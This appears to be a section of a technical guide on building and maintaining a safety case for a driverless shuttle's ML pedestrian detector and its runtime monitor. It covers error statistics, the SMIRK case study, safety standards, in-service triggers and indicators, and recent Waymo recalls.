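| Top claim | On its route, in daylight and at up to 25 km/h, errors of detector version 4 cause at most one contact or injury per 10 million km | Claims 1 to 5, combined in the accident-rate formula |
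| Claim 1 | The developers know the ten kinds of dangerous error, which together occur at most once per 10,000 km | Hazard analysis, separate reviews, and 63,000 km of labelled driving with two such errors |
| Claim 2 | Some monitor is responsible for each kind | The table of errors and monitors, which has one empty row |
| Claim 3 | The monitor flags at least 99.6% of each kind in time and causes at most one needless stop per 1,000 km | 1,300 errors of each of nine kinds, all flagged in time; 10,000 km of ordinary driving with four needless stops |
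| Claim 4 | Braking works after at least 99.5% of timely alarms | 600 brake tests on level, sloping and wet roads, without a failure |
| Claim 5 | Claims 1 to 4 stay true in service | Retesting after updates, and reviews of fleet data |
| Side claim | The rates can be combined, and the monitor works when the detector fails | Tests on version 4's own errors, and fault injection |
| Assumptions | An unhandled error leads to contact at most 10% of the time; one needless stop in 100,000 injures someone; test dummies reflect the laser as people do | Simulations, incident records and measurements of clothing |
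| Unresolved defeater | The monitor does not detect a person lying on the road | 30 tests, no alarms |

A reviewer can check these rates with the accident-rate formula. They give 0.9 contacts and 0.1 injuries per 10 million km, a total of 1.0, the same as at the medium alarm threshold.

Testing 750 errors would be enough for one kind of error, but with nine kinds, the chance that at least one of the nine results is too optimistic could be as high as 45%. Testing 1,300 errors of each kind lowers that limit to 5%. The same problem affects the overall argument, which relies on four measured rates, for dangerous errors, detection, needless stops and braking. If each has a 5% chance of being too optimistic, the developers can be sure of only 80% confidence that all four hold, before they consider the assumptions.

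The developers can't make the top claim because of the person lying on the road. The total of 1.0 leaves no room for errors that the monitor never catches, and someone who has fainted can't step aside, so the 10% chance of contact doesn't apply. Suppose only one dangerous error in 10,000 involves such a person, which is one per 100 million km. If each leads to contact, these errors use up a tenth of the target. To show from driving records that they are no more frequent than this, the developers would need 300 million km without such an error.

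More testing of the current monitor therefore won't resolve this defeater. The developers have to add the second, lower laser or put an attendant on board, and relying on an attendant requires its own evidence. If the attendant brakes 1.5 seconds after seeing someone, the shuttle travels more than 18 m before it stops, so the attendant has to notice a person lying on the road from about 20 m away, including the usual margin. Until one of these measures is in place and tested, the defeater should stay in the safety case, marked as unresolved.

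### Why an AUROC of 0.98 is not enough

A safety case would be much weaker if it relied only on the monitor's AUROC of 0.98 to show that the monitor will catch the detector's errors. That figure may be correct, but it does not establish any of the five claims.

Suppose a monitor scores 96% of dangerous errors above every safe output and gives the other 4% random scores. Its AUROC is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. With any threshold high enough to avoid frequent needless stops, the monitor would miss almost all of that 4%, ten times the acceptable share for the shuttle. The missed errors could all be of one kind, such as errors involving people who step out from behind vans.

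The sentence also doesn't define an error, which could have been a missed person in the braking zone or a slightly misplaced box around someone on a bench. It omits the threshold, the deadline and the detector version, and doesn't address whether the brakes work.

A statement that could serve as evidence is longer and narrower: "With a threshold fixed before the test, the monitor flagged all 1,300 errors in which detector version 4 missed a person in unusual glare, each before the braking deadline." A reviewer can match this statement to one row in the list of errors and to one part of claim 3, then ask where the 1,300 errors came from.

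### How SMIRK argues for its monitor

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK, their simulated emergency-braking system. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, still uses it as an example of combining a GSN safety case with an out-of-distribution monitor.

In SMIRK, an autoencoder checks the detection after the radar has predicted a collision and the neural network has found a pedestrian. SMIRK does not brake if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but the background obscured the differences between people and other objects. They now use only the pixels around the detected pedestrian, stretched to a standard shape. The check is off for objects less than 10 m away, because at close range it could not reliably tell people from the cylinders used as test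 objects.

The argument follows AMLAS. It relies on a "safety cage", which consists of this check and some simple plausibility rules. The safety cage supports the claims that the system sufficiently monitors for wrong inputs and outputs and that it responds to them acceptably, by leaving the braking to the driver.

That argument covers only phantom braking. The autoencoder runs only after the network has found a pedestrian, so it can't catch a missed pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues rate as the more severe hazard. For that hazard, the safety case relies on the network's test results and the driver.

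The check also causes misses. The next table shows results on the verification data, which engineers from a separate company used to test the model. False positives include boxes that fit a real pedestrian badly.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
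| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK meets its limit on false positives only with the autoencoder, which also raises the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row casts doubt on this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, while the results use a limit of 3%. With the autoencoder, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

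About 92% of the additional misses involve the only man in the verification data, a construction worker. The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected him because of how he was dressed. The policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" makes this worse, because SMIRK keeps ignoring an object after rejecting it once.

Borg and colleagues deserve credit for exposing the problem by using different pedestrian figures for training, internal tests and verification. On the internal test data, the autoencoder raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 m only from 0.28% to 0.31%, so a project that stopped testing there would have concluded that the check did almost no harm.

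They also tested the whole system. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. This is reassuring about the construction worker, who appeared in four of the encounters. But even if the encounters were independent, 25 successes would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK brakes in at least about 89% of such encounters. In 13 encounters with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, it never braked. This shows that SMIRK can reject geometric shapes in an otherwise empty landscape, but it is weak evidence that SMIRK would reject a deer or a litter bin on a real road.

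The figures also don't show whether the autoencoder makes SMIRK safer overall. About 97% of the verification images show a pedestrian, but most images from a real country road would not, so false positives would matter more there than they do in this data. The developers would need to weight both kinds of error by how often they occur and how much harm they do. The shuttle's developers can't copy the argument in any case, because the shuttle has no driver to take over when the monitor cancels the braking.

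### What standards and regulators require

Official documents set the framework for a monitoring argument but leave most of its content to the developer. Borg and colleagues note that standards such as ISO 21448 state high-level requirements for a safety case, while each organisation decides how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly place UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, among those that set objectives without prescribing how to meet them.

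More specific documents on ML have followed or are on the way. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed guidance on AI trustworthiness in NPA 2025-07. The industry is also writing a standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and its American partner SAE calls ARP6983. According to EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, ED-324 is a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due by 30 June 2027.

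| Document | Stage | Relevance to a monitoring argument |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Published | Requires a safety case, fault injection, and indicators that show in service whether the claims still hold |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Requires tests in known hazardous scenarios, an evaluation of the risk from unknown ones, and monitoring in the field |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Covers the assurance argument for AI in road vehicles, including measures during operation |
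| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Proposes ways to show that an AI system in aviation is trustworthy |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Will cover the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use ML |

Only the first three are relevant to the shuttle. The developers should cite the edition and clause that each part of their argument addresses, because the wording changes between editions. Anyone who relies on the aviation documents should check what EASA and EUROCAE have adopted since, because a proposal or draft can change before it takes effect.

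Citing a standard does not supply numerical targets for the monitor. A developer can follow ISO 21448 and still have to justify why a detection rate of 99.6% is enough and 95% is not.

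## Checking in operation that the argument still holds

A safety case describes the shuttle, its route and its detector as they were when testing ended. Afterwards, a school may open beside the route, a camera bracket may work loose, or people may start wearing clothes unlike any in the detector's training data. Claim 5 in the shuttle's argument is that the other four claims stay true despite such changes. To uphold this claim, the operator needs data from the whole fleet and someone with the authority to act on them.

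### From claims to triggers

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, use the safety case itself to decide what to watch. Their method has four steps:

1. Take one element of the safety case, such as a claim, an assumption or a test result.
2. Ask what foreseeable event in service could defeat it, and write the answer as a challenge, for example "the observed performance does not meet the requirement".
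3. Name the counter-evidence that would make the challenge true.
4. Define what to observe, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger, which is the value at which the counter-evidence counts as present.

Their example is a car that detects objects with a learned model. The next table shows four of its nine triggers.

| What would be in doubt | What to observe | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
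| The detector meets its safety requirement | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | 10% above the rate in tests |
| The tests match the real operating conditions | Camera images from inside the ODD | Light levels, surfaces, colours | Images outside the test distribution |
| The camera is accurate | Calibration records | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
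| The running detector is the one the developers assured | Software version | Any change to the detector | A version nobody has approved |

The main benefit is traceability. When the calibration trigger fires, engineers can look up every claim that depends on the camera. However, the method can only produce triggers for events that someone foresees. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left testing it on in-service vehicles for later work.

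Anyone can check whether the calibration and version triggers have been met. The trigger for missed pedestrians is harder to use because it depends on an event count that varies by chance.

### Telling a 10% rise from chance

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy chose 10% because the car in their example did comfortably better in tests than required. A 10% rise would still be within the requirement, so the trigger only starts an assessment. This is a sensible early warning, but it works only if the count is large.

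Suppose the tests showed one miss per 1,000 miles. Misses come in whole numbers, so the trigger fires at two or more misses in any 1,000 miles. That happens 26% of the time if the true rate is unchanged and 30% of the time if it has risen by 10%, so the trigger barely distinguishes the two cases.

Counting over a longer distance helps. If engineers expect m independent misses, the actual number typically varies by about √m. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of a false trigger and want an 80% chance of noticing a true rise of 10%. They then need

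0.1 m = 1.645 √m + 0.842 √(1.1 m),

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. The solution is m ≈ 640. The trigger has to sit at 682 misses, which is only 6.5% above the expected number. If the engineers put it at 10% above, they would catch a true rise of 10% only about half the time.

Even 640 is optimistic, because it is enough only if the rate from the tests is exact. If the tests covered the same distance as the period in service, the engineers would need about 1,260 expected misses in the tests and as many in service.

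The next table applies this to the shuttle's dangerous errors, which occur at most once per 10,000 km. It assumes that the operator finds them all and that 20 shuttles together drive 1.5 million km a year.

| True rise in the error rate | Errors expected without the rise | Trigger | Distance | Time for 20 shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 640 | 682 | 6.4 million km | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 30 | 40 | 300,000 km | 10 weeks |
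| Twofold | 10 | 16 | 100,000 km | 3.5 weeks |
| Tenfold | 0.3 | 2 | 3,000 km | Less than a day |

More frequent checks also raise the chance of a false trigger. If monthly checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false trigger, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

A 10% trigger is therefore reasonable for common, mostly harmless errors. If the detector misses a person far from the vehicle's path once per kilometre, 640 km of driving is enough. Dangerous errors, which are rarer, require either a coarser trigger or monitoring a more frequent event that tends to rise with them.

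Engineers can also derive the threshold from the accident target instead of choosing a round percentage. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, do this for the hardware of an automated guided vehicle. From a fault tree, they calculate how far each component's failure rate could rise before the whole system exceeds its limit. They record that maximum in a contract linked to the relevant part of the safety argument. In their example, the control system could fail about 8.5 times as often as assumed before it violates its contract.

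The shuttle has no such slack, because its claimed rates add up to exactly the target of one contact or injury per 10 million km. If dangerous errors doubled, the shuttle would miss that target long before the operator could be sure of the increase. The developers should leave enough slack that the shuttle would still meet the target after the smallest increase the fleet can detect in a reasonable time.

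### Finding errors that nobody noticed

All these counts depend on finding missed pedestrians after the event. If reviewers search only the times when the monitor raised an alarm, they find only the misses it caught, so its detection rate looks perfect however poor it is. If the monitor starts to fail, they also find fewer misses, which can make the detector appear to be improving.

Suppose the fleet makes 150 dangerous errors a year and the monitor flags 149. Reviewers who check every alarm, but nothing else, count 149 errors. An engineer then installs a new noise filter for the laser, and the monitor flags only 75 of the next year's 150 errors. The number of unflagged errors has risen from one to 75, but the reviewers count only the 75 flagged errors and report that the detector's errors have halved.

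Reviewers can find cases that raised no alarm by relabelling recordings with hindsight. If the detector first draws a box round a person 8 m away, reviewers can follow that person backwards through the recording to see when they entered the braking zone. This only finds late detections. To find people the detector never boxed, the operator can run a larger network on the recordings, with no time limit and with access to later images. That network may miss some of the same people, so reviewers still have to label a sample by hand.

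Reviewing the cases in which the laser and the camera disagree takes less work, although someone has to decide which objects are people and which are bushes. This review can't find errors that both sensors make.

Near misses reveal some of those, such as when the shuttle passes within a metre of someone without slowing down or a pedestrian jumps aside. Passengers' complaints, site cameras and police reports also help because they don't depend on the shuttle's software. In Austin, Texas, school buses have cameras that photograph vehicles passing while the bus's stop arm is out. Video evidence helped US investigators reconstruct how a driverless car passed a bus there, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes.

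Only a random audit of quiet periods can estimate how many errors every other search has missed, and the estimate is weak if the audit covers only a small share of the driving. Suppose reviewers check a random 1% of the year's quiet driving, about 15,000 km, and find no errors. If there were n missed errors, the chance of finding none would be 0.99ⁿ, which stays above 5% up to n = 298. The result is therefore compatible with nearly 300 missed errors, twice as many as the fleet was expected to make in total. If reviewers find one error, the estimate is about 100 missed errors, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 560.

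Reviewers do better by concentrating on moments when people are close. If someone is near the path in 2% of the quiet driving, the same effort lets reviewers check half of those moments, and if they find no missed errors, there were probably no more than four in all of them. The operator must identify these moments with something other than the detector, such as fixed cameras at the crossings. Reviewers should also keep checking a small random sample of everything else, because people also appear where nobody expects them.

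### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 makes such measurements part of the safety case and calls them safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric and a threshold tied to a particular claim. A camera's miss rate of 1% is not an SPI by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the vehicle and its other sensors. A measure of smooth cornering, which may matter to passengers, is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it.

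Lagging indicators count harm or incidents that have already happened, while leading indicators give earlier warning. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) says that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how slow lagging indicators can be. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, the first in December 2022. Waymo released the completed software repair in November 2024 and decided on a recall in May 2025. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened its investigation.

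The next table gives possible indicators for the shuttle's five claims.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developers know the dangerous errors | Errors found by any route | 16 in 100,000 km, or one that fits none of the ten listed kinds |
| 2. Some monitor is responsible for each kind | Laser self-test | Any drive with a failed test |
| 3. The monitor flags the errors in time | Dangerous errors without a timely alarm | Three in 1.5 million km |
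| 4. The fallback works | Deceleration in each emergency stop | Any stop below 3 m/s² |
| 5. The claims stay true | Events of a kind that engineers have supposedly fixed | One |

The threshold for claim 3 follows from the required detection rate of 99.6%. A monitor that meets this rate should miss about 0.6 of 150 errors a year, and would miss three or more in only 2% of years.

Koopman and Kane point out that some violations show up only across a fleet. One contact in the shuttles' first 1.5 million km doesn't show that they are missing a target of one per 10 million km, because there is a 14% chance of at least one even if they meet it. Two contacts would be strong evidence that they are missing it, because the chance of at least two would be only 1% if they met it. The operator should still investigate the first contact at once, since its cause may be a fault that every shuttle shares.

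Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. For example, the indicator for claim 3 stays at zero if nobody audits the quiet periods. Ratiu and colleagues propose meta-SPIs to check the indicators, as a starting point that they had not yet validated. One meta-SPI detects losses that no lower-level indicator predicted, another detects new violations that arrive before engineers have finished analysing earlier ones, and a third detects violations that continue after the response meant to stop them.

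### Updating confidence as data arrive

A threshold check has two possible results, yes or no. In a dynamic assurance case, engineers or software also recalculate the level of confidence in a claim as the system operates. Ratiu and colleagues credit Denney, Pai and Habli with the idea of a dynamic safety case, but object that this early research does not explain how to define the monitors or respond to violations.

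The calculation for a single claim is straightforward. Before release, the shuttle's developers found two dangerous errors in 63,000 km of labelled driving. If they start by treating all error rates as equally likely, the probability that the true rate is at most one per 10,000 km is

P(rate ≤ 1/10,000 km) = 1 − e^(−6.3) (1 + 6.3 + 6.3²/2) ≈ 95%,

where 6.3 is the number of errors expected at that limit. Suppose the operator then finds six more errors in the next 40,000 km, making eight in 103,000 km. The same calculation gives 70%. With only one more error it would have given 99%.

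The number can be misleading because it pools old and new data as if the rate had never changed. A long good record from before the school opened would hide a recent rise. Separate totals for each detector version, route and season reduce that problem. The calculation also treats errors the operator missed as if they hadn't happened, so confidence grows faster when auditing is worse.

### Three recalls

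Three problems at Waymo show different ways an argument can fail in service. The timelines of the faults and repairs come mostly from Waymo's own filings. Waymo's safety case has its own structure, so matching these problems to the shuttle's five claims is an interpretation.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on while children might still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A much older feature, designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, had not caused this problem before. After the release, some cars wrongly concluded that they were in the way. Claim 5 failed because the change to prediction invalidated the evidence from earlier driving about the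 older feature.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded an event on 22 September that engineers later identified as the first. In October, a rising rate of such events led them to the cause. Meanwhile, the regulator had opened an investigation, prompted by media reports according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The repair reached all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. The events caused no collisions, though the fleet covered about 16 million miles in that time, based on the 2 million miles a week reported in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

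On 12 January 2026, a repaired car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had recognised the danger in time but the response was wrong, so claim 4 failed. Five other cars passed the same bus, and nobody was hit. The findings of the NTSB, the US accident investigator, are preliminary. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator began asking whether the 2025 repair had worked at all, because most of the violations came after it.

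**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it slowed down but still drove into the flood. This is a clear failure of claim 4, and a higher detection rate would not have helped. On the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high flood risk, without waiting for a final repair.

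In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then introduced measures to improve how its cars handle closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May events to cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The Phoenix cars had not recognised the closures, so claim 3 failed there. In the Bay Area, the cars' response, which claim 4 covers, may also have been at fault.

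Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An update on 6 November was meant to reduce exposure to such lanes. A few days later, three more cars entered them (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Ratiu and colleagues' check for ineffective responses should detect this pattern. Claim 5 had failed because the repair succeeded in testing but not on the road.

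On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every US market. The recall filed on 19 November covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final remedy yet. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if both statements are true, a specific claim about closed lanes can still be false.

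### Who acts on a trigger, and how

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend naming an organisation to collect the data and review the triggers. This can be awkward for privately owned cars, since the manufacturer, independent garages and individual owners may each hold part of the information. It is easier for a fleet operator. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee decides on restrictions and urgent software changes, while a Safety Board decides on recalls. Regulators set some of the deadlines and can impose their own restrictions. In the flood case, NHTSA required Waymo to submit an amended report once it had a final remedy.

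For the shuttle, the duty manager should be able to slow or stop the fleet on the day a trigger fires, before anyone knows the cause. The safety manager can then trace which claims are affected. If the detector comes from a supplier, the contract must require the supplier to investigate, because the operator can't repair a network it has no access to. Someone who didn't develop the repair should approve the return to normal service.

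The target rate allows the 20 shuttles 0.15 contacts or injuries a year. If a fault makes accidents ten times as frequent, a delay of about five weeks uses up the whole year's allowance.

**Rebuttal** means keeping the claim because the counter-evidence does not defeat it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give the example of extra missed detections that another sensor fully compensates for. They also allow a rebuttal if the event arose from unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur, but this second ground is easy to abuse. On the shuttle, a rebuttal that relies on the laser should include evidence that the laser detected the people in those encounters, and one that relies on rare weather should include a figure for how often that weather occurs.

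**Restricted use** suits a fault that engineers can confine to certain conditions. The restriction has to address the claim that failed. Slowing to 15 km/h cuts the distance the shuttle needs to react and stop from 11.5 m to 5 m, which helps when people step out from behind vans but not when no sensor detects a person lying on the road. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy add that the safety case must state the restriction in its top claim for as long as it applies.

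A repair must be tested before release and checked again in service. If a fault caused one error per 5,000 km, the fleet must drive 15,000 km without a recurrence to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all. Showing that it has fallen to a tenth takes 150,000 km, or about five weeks for the whole fleet. The operator should lift restrictions in stages over that period.

**Withdrawal** is necessary if no restriction avoids the danger, or if events continue under the current restriction. Ratiu and colleagues would tighten the restrictions immediately in that situation, grounding the fleet if necessary. The operator should write down in advance how many recurrences will lead to withdrawal, because people who have just spent weeks on a repair are poorly placed to judge whether it has failed.
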